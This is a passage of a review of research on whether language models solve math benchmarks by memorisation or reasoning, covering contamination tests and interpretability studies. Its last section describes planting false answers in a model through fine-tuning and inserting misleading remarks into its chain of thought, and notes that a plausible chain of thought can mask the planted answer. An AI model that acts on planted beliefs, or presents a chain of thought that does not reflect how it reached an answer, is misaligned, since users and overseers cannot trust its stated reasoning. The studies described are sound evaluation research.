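| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0.0 |

Pythia-1.4B is the reference model because its training text is older than both MATH and GSM8K. Qwen3-4B scored three times as high as Pythia on MATH and more than twenty times as high on GSM8K. Pythia's 14.9% on MATH is a rough estimate of the method's false positive rate, although the competition problems in MATH may have been online before the benchmark was compiled.

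Senatorov and colleagues infer that models could solve much of the MATH test set by recall. The scores are not enough to establish this, because they measure how predictable a problem's text is, and a model may have seen the text many times without being able to produce the answer from memory.

The alteration in GSM8K+ is substantial, so its zeros don't show that a small alteration removes the contamination. Each word problem stays the same, but the prompt gives +, −, × and ÷ new meanings that differ from problem to problem. If a + b meant a plus twice b, for example, and division kept its usual meaning, the answer to the clip problem would be 48 + 2 × 24 = 96. A memorised answer of 72 would then be wrong, as the researchers intended.

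But a model that had memorised the word problems would still have them memorised. The score probably falls to zero because every GSM8K+ prompt contains definitions in the same form, and these become much easier to predict after a few examples. That would make Δ positive whether or not the model had memorised the problem about the clips.

### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Before most of these methods existed, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for memorisation more directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would give a total profit of $24 (the answer is $44).

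A new test can be harder than the old one, and few perturbation tests have controlled for this as carefully as GSM1k, which was matched to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. The match was then checked in several ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another fourteen people had 15 minutes on each test and solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both.

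The largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k was 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a 2-point gap but not an 8-point one.

To test whether contamination caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract calls the same figure a squared correlation). The Llema models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap, so seeing test problems does not always inflate a score. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of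 the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about correct solutions reached it through the reward model used in its training.

A model with an inflated benchmark score can still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right. It lost about 20 points on the GSM-Symbolic variants. GSM1k's answers match GSM8K's in size, but the GSM-Symbolic variants contain larger numbers, so the difference fits the earlier finding that arithmetic errors caused much of Phi-2's drop on GSM-Symbolic.

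The strongest models may have had no gap because their developers filtered the training data better, or because a model that can solve such problems gains nothing from having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

### Training models on known puzzles

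The studies discussed so far had to infer what was in the training data. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training models on puzzles they had created.

The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says of herself and Ben, "We are both knaves," she must be a knave, because a knight could not say this. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight. If she instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," the solution is reversed. A knave could not say this, because it would be true, so Ann is a knight and Ben is the knave. A program can make such changes to any puzzle and work out the new solution.

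Their memorisation score combines accuracy with consistency:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 54 of those 90 in their altered form as well, the ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Multiplying by accuracy keeps the score low for a model that simply can't do the puzzles.

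A high score does not by itself prove memorisation. A model with an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, seen or unseen, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorised anything. The experiment therefore compares puzzles from the training set with similar ones that the model never saw.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles involving two to eight people, with up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles with three or five people. Both models generally had higher memorisation scores on training puzzles than on new ones, reaching about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more failures than changing its wording.

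The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles about groups of one size generally improved accuracy on groups of other sizes. After GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. As Llama 3 8B trained, it memorised more puzzles, but when the puzzles it had solved were changed, it failed a smaller share of them.

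Llama 3 8B became more accurate on new puzzles even when every answer in its training set had at least one person's role reversed. This improvement can't have come from storing correct solutions. The model may have learned from the roles that remained correct. GPT-4o mini improved when no more than half of its training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

One kind of change, stating that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced the models' accuracy to nearly zero and gave Llama 3 8B a memorisation score of about 0.8. As with the redefined symbols in the Inverse Scaling Prize, the models probably relied on the usual meanings of the words rather than on memory of particular puzzles, so this part of the score deserves less weight.

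The experiment covers two models on one type of puzzle, and neither model is close to the strongest of 2026. But it shows that a model can memorise problems and learn a general method in the same training run, so finding that a model has memorised its test problems does not show that it cannot solve new ones.

### Checking for the old answer

If a number in a problem is changed and the model still gives the original answer, recall is much more likely than if it gives a different wrong answer, because arithmetic slips and misread instructions are not especially likely to produce the original answer.

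Liu, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea in a test called NumEdit, described in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026). They used 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K in 11 languages and three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on the larger one's output). They kept only problems that a model had answered correctly without writing any working in at least one of ten attempts. The model could have calculated the answer internally or memorised it. They then changed one number in each problem and checked whether any of ten new attempts gave the old answer. As a control, they also paraphrased the problems without changing the numbers.

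The results for English are in the table.

| Model | Old answer after a number change, no working | Old answer after a number change, with working | Correct after a paraphrase, no working | Correct after a paraphrase, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The models gave the old answer less often when they wrote out their working, and they handled paraphrases well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some problems but mostly recalculate. The old-answer figures are upper limits. A check with another model found that about 10% of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged, so a model that solved one of those problems correctly would be counted as having recalled it.

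Scoring over ten attempts raises the figures further. If a single attempt had a 2% chance of matching the old answer by accident, at least one of ten independent attempts would match it 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of the time. Such matches are most likely when a model has to guess without working through the problem and the answers are small whole numbers. The sample was also the most suspicious part of the test set, so 20% or 30% of it is a smaller share of all the problems. Reporting how often a single attempt gave the old answer, alongside the rate for another number of similar size, would make it much easier to distinguish memorised answers from accidental matches.

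*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models still give the original answer to a problem after it has been reversed. In the reversed version, the original answer becomes a given fact and one of the original numbers becomes the unknown. The clip problem would then state that Natalia sold 72 clips in all and ask how many she sold in April. The 20 open-weight models tested gave the original answer in 2.9% of responses to the reversed MATH-500 problems, 1.4% for GSM8K, 1.1% for AIME 2024 and 0.4% for AIME 2025.

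The decline on newer tests is consistent with contamination, since models have had less opportunity to see recent problems. But a reversed problem contains the old answer, so a model can repeat 72 by copying it from the prompt. This makes the design weaker than NumEdit, where the old answer usually no longer appears in the problem. The highest rate, 5.7%, came from a cruder version of the reversed GSM8K problems that left the original question in place, so some models may have answered that question instead. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation suggestive but not conclusive.

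### Real names and invented ones

A model can also use memorised facts about the subject of a question. Changing the first names did not lower accuracy in GSM-Symbolic, but a name like Sophie is not linked to any facts that would help with a sum about toys. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) tested names that are linked to facts.

One test uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions written about each. A program made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones. Rules kept the versions coherent, for example by making the numbers of injured and dead add up to the total number of casualties. Replacing these details changes the answers to some questions but not others.

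All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed. Every drop was statistically significant, even though the analysis resampled whole documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, lost 7.8 points. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse.

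The strong memorisation claim is that models recall stored answers instead of reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues tested it by counting how many wrong answers to fictitious questions matched the true answer from the real article. On reasoning questions, 1.0% to 3.2% did. Even a model that got half of the fictitious questions wrong would lose at most 1.6 percentage points this way, far less than the accuracy drops they found.

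Their count would miss partial recall. A model might remember the real launch year, subtract it from an invented landing year and reach a number that matches neither version. Accuracy in the three models they highlight was lowest when about half the details were invented, which suggests that familiar and invented facts can interfere with each other. Some of the drop may also have a more innocent explanation. A model that reads a familiar article can draw on its memory as well as the text, so it may still answer correctly after misreading a fact. Replacing the names removes that help without making the model worse at reasoning.

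Longer reasoning before answering did not close the gap for GPT-OSS-20B. Across all question types, the model scored 3.1 points lower on the fictitious versions at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points lower at the medium and high settings.

Pure recall also can't account for what the strongest models have done. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the machine-checked proof is correct. Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because no earlier proof existed. Narrower fragility remains possible, because a proof checker rejects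 faulty steps until the argument holds, whereas a perturbation test counts every slip in an unchecked answer.

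## Evidence from inside the models

Accuracy tests compare the text that goes into a model with the text that comes out. Researchers who can download a model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes in between, switch off some of its parts, or copy numbers from one run into another. If a model stops solving an unchanged problem when they switch off one part, it was relying on that part, which an accuracy score can't show.

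Most of this work covers open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their strongest models. The tasks are also few and mostly short, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong in a language model than of how often it goes wrong in the strongest models.

### Attention, the causal mask and layers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens, using weights that add up to 1. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A second step then processes each token's vector separately, using many small units called neurons.

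The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the input. In the clip problem, the vector for "48" therefore can't include information from the later words "half as many", although the vectors for those words can include information from "48".

### Why the start of a text gains influence

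Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask alone creates a bias towards the start of a text. The first token attends only to itself. The second also takes in information from the first. The third takes in information from the first directly and, from the second layer onwards, also through the second.

The table shows how much of the third token's vector comes from each token if every token divides its attention equally among all the tokens it can see.

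| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The theorem covers unequal attention too. If t is the number of layers after the first, the share that comes from the token in position j, for any j after the first, is at most

c × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where c and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bracket is less than 1, so this limit shrinks towards zero as layers are added, and the first token's share approaches 100%. The theorem guarantees only that ε is above zero. If it is tiny, a real model with a few dozen layers might show little of the effect.

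Positional encoding, which tells a model where each token stands, pulls the other way. A simple kind lowers the attention score by an amount m for every token of distance, so the weight on a token x places back is roughly proportional to e^(−mx). In a single layer, nearby tokens therefore get the most weight. Over several layers, though, information can reach a token in several shorter hops, and the number of possible routes grows with distance. In a three-layer network, six routes lead from a token to the one two places back. Up to constant factors,

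influence at distance x = (t + x)!/(t! x!) × e^(−mx).

The first factor counts the routes and the second is the decay. Their product peaks about x = t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. If each extra token of distance halves the weight, the peak is about 10 tokens back in an 11-layer network and about 30 in a 31-layer one. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, has a similar but much weaker decay, so it does less to offset the pull towards the start.

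Wu and colleagues tested for position bias in small networks made only of attention layers, which had to find a matching item among eight and give its label. Deeper networks favoured early items even when the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training examples. The familiar preference for both ends over the middle appeared only when the training examples favoured both ends, so training data can also create position bias.

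The theory fits the position results only loosely. It concerns the first tokens of a prompt, which often belong to the instructions rather than the first question. It also does not explain why the six large models in Math-RoB showed no steady decline from the first question to the third. The equations leave out the way real models carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer. But the bias does not depend on what the tokens mean, so a model could have it without having memorised any of the questions.

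### Attention to earlier problems

Golikov and colleagues looked for a more specific cause of the losses they found when a model solves several AIME problems in a row. They gave models three problems followed by a fourth, and measured how much attention the tokens of the fourth solution paid to the earlier problems and their solutions. For one token and one head, the share is the sum of the weights on all the earlier tokens. For a layer,

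average share = (1/(H × T)) × Σ (share for each head and token),

where H is the number of heads and T the number of tokens in the fourth problem and its solution. For example, a token that puts weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 on three earlier tokens, and nothing on the others, has a share of 12%.

Golikov and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-30B and the 7B and 32B versions of Nemotron. In the early layers, attention was concentrated on the current problem. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% went to the earlier problems and up to 32.9% to the instructions at the start. They conclude that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, and suggest that future models should clear their working between steps.

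The measurement does not establish that. Three earlier problems with solutions of similar length would make up at least three quarters of the text, so a model that spread its attention evenly would give them most of it. The models gave them far less than that. A large attention weight also need not mean a large effect on the answer, since models often put a lot of weight on the first few tokens whatever their content. Golikov and colleagues did not report whether the share of attention on the earlier problems was higher in wrong solutions than in right ones, and they did not block attention to those problems to see whether accuracy recovered. Either check would have provided much stronger evidence.

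*AhaPro* (2026) describes a rough version of the second check on picture puzzles with two newer models. The researchers removed a model's earlier reasoning from the prompt but kept the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence. The rate at which the model stuck to a wrong answer fell by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. Correct answers rose only slightly, and the models made more mistakes on puzzles they had been getting right. Earlier reasoning can therefore keep a model on a wrong answer, but it can also be useful. The removed reasoning was about the same puzzle, so the result may not carry over to unrelated problems.

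### Prompts that put the passage last

The causal mask has a clearer effect when the parts of a prompt come in an awkward order. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first. It fell to 54.5%, about the same as with no passage, when the passage came after the question and the options.

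Ok and Lee considered three explanations. If the second layout were merely unfamiliar, solved examples in that layout should have helped a lot, but five of them added only 3.1 points. If the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, they should have been unable to repeat them, but they did so correctly 94.7% of the time. The third explanation is that the attention mask prevents options placed before the passage from attending to it. Their vectors therefore contain nothing about the passage, and the model has to compare the options with it in a single step at the end.

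One study changed models' internal calculations to test whether accuracy depends on the options attending to the passage. When the passage came first, blocking the options from attending to it lowered accuracy to 42.5%. When the passage came last, replacing the options' vectors with those from passage-first prompts (activation patching) raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which requires no internal change, added 8.2 points.

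These interventions are good evidence that the mask causes the gap, though it may not be the only cause. Patching closed only about two fifths of the gap, and blocking lowered accuracy well below the level of the awkward layout, so it probably damaged something else as well. Writing out a chain of thought, whose tokens can attend to the whole prompt, halved the gap to 7.5 points, and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash cut it from 11.8 points to 2.0. The mask works the same way on unpublished text, so the loss of accuracy is not evidence of memorisation.

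Ok and Lee reordered the parts of a prompt without changing the wording of the instructions. Two other studies measured attention to added instructions, such as a limit on length. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), models that broke such a rule after reasoning generally attended less to it while writing the answer. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), models that got the task itself wrong attended more to the added rule than successful ones, especially towards the end of the response. A rule and a problem may compete for attention. But a model that is already struggling may also attend more to its instructions, and neither comparison shows whether the difficulty or the change in attention came first.

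### Arithmetic from many small rules

The most useful question about numerical fragility is how a model does arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether four models, including Llama 3 8B, had learned a general procedure, like column subtraction, or had stored the answers. The models are now old, and the study used bare arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68.

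"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" found that the models it studied do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, each carried out by one or a few neurons, rather than with a general algorithm or memorised answers. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Another rule might respond when the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the likelihood of the numbers that fit it, and for 226 − 68 the combined effect favours 158.

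The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums the rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall further partly because other rules still applied to those sums. In another experiment, they switched off neurons belonging to the rules that should matter for a particular sum. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

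A model that works this way can get 48 + 24 right and a similar sum wrong without having seen either. Wrong answers came mainly from rules that promoted the correct number too weakly. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. Changing the numbers in a word problem changes which rules apply, so accuracy can fall even if the model has no memory of the original problem.

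The experiment covered only single operations on numbers that Llama encodes as one token (up to 1,000), with no written steps. Models that split numbers into separate digits might work differently, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied how three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters state a final answer after writing their working. He took GSM8K problems the models had solved, edited the numbers in the models' solutions, and had each model complete only the final answer.

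An edited solution to the clip problem might give wrong figures for April and May but still end with 72. The table shows how often each model then gave the correct answer.

| Numbers in the solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Only the final answer right | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All right | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Liu's copy measure, the second row minus the first, is about 92, 87 and 54 points. Gemma's figure is lower partly because the procedure disrupts the model, which repeated its correct answer only 60% of the time even when its own solution was unaltered. Correct intermediate steps made almost no difference once the correct answer was present.

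Liu then added a wrong number after the correct answer. Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time, while Gemma did so 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where the procedure worked. The copying could override a calculation the model was able to do. Qwen was right 7.6% of the time when it saw correct steps followed by a wrong final number, compared with 39.9% when the solution stopped just before the answer.

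Copying is often reasonable. If a worked solution ends with "the answer is 73", a person asked to fill in the final answer would probably write 73 too. The models were also sensitive to wording. When the added text was only "Note:" and a number, Qwen copied the number 21% of the time and Llama 34%. Liu makes no claim about how the models work out the steps.

The larger models copied wrong numbers less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. Their copy measures were still high, at 94 and 80 points, so both relied on finding the correct answer in the solution. Two models and 200 problems are only weak evidence of how model size affects copying.

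The shortcut does not explain why new numbers lower accuracy. A model can copy 45 as easily as 72, so the mistakes must come from the earlier steps, and copying passes them on. Liu also shuffled the steps of solutions to GSM-Symbolic problems. Qwen kept 73% of the benefit of a written solution and Llama kept 81%, close to the 68% and 83% they kept on GSM8K. The shortcut therefore does not seem to depend on familiar problems.

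### A planted answer against written reasoning

The contamination tests look for answers a model may have memorised. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead planted a false memory and checked whether the model's reasoning could overcome it. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

To plant a memory, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a question paired with a wrong answer. When the model had to reply immediately, it gave the planted answer on between 87.5% and 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject. To interfere with the reasoning, they left the model's memory unchanged and added a misleading remark to its chain of thought, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B. They also combined the two methods, so that the remark and the planted memory supported different wrong answers.

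The table shows the results for 400 questions with short free-form answers. The first two models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the other two through reinforcement learning.

| Model | Gave the planted answer | Followed the remark | Both present: planted answer | Both present: remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 12.1% |
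| Phi-4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

With a chain of thought and no misleading remark, the models gave the planted answer to at most a third of these questions. R1-Qwen-7B's last two figures look odd, because a remark pointing to another answer should not make the planted answer more common. In another of the paper's experiments, the same model followed the remark 76.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 5.9% of the time, so the two figures in this table may be swapped.

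On multiple-choice questions, both kinds of interference worked less well in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and less well on larger models. The models trained by reinforcement learning were less affected than those trained by imitation. The two groups also come from different model families, so the type of training may not be the only reason.

Wang and colleagues then traced the effect to particular heads in R1-Llama-8B, selecting the 5% whose activity best predicted whether the model would give the planted answer. Replacing their activity with that of the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse swap produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1%. This is strong evidence that a small part of the model controls the choice between the two answers, at least for this model and this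 kind of memory. When the model gave the answer it reached by reasoning, the planted answer started out more likely but became less so as the chain of thought went on.

A planted answer could also shape the model's reasoning. R1-Qwen-7B originally placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the correct part of the mitochondrion. After the extra training, it weighed the alternatives over several paragraphs and settled on the wrong part. A plausible chain of thought therefore does not prove that the model reached its answer by reasoning.

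The experiment shows that recall and reasoning can compete within one response, but not how often they do so on ordinary benchmarks. Eight rounds of training on a single wrong answer may affect a model much more than a few appearances of a problem among trillions of training tokens. The remark is also an imperfect test of reasoning, since a model that follows it is deferring to a supposed expert. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger ones behave the same way.
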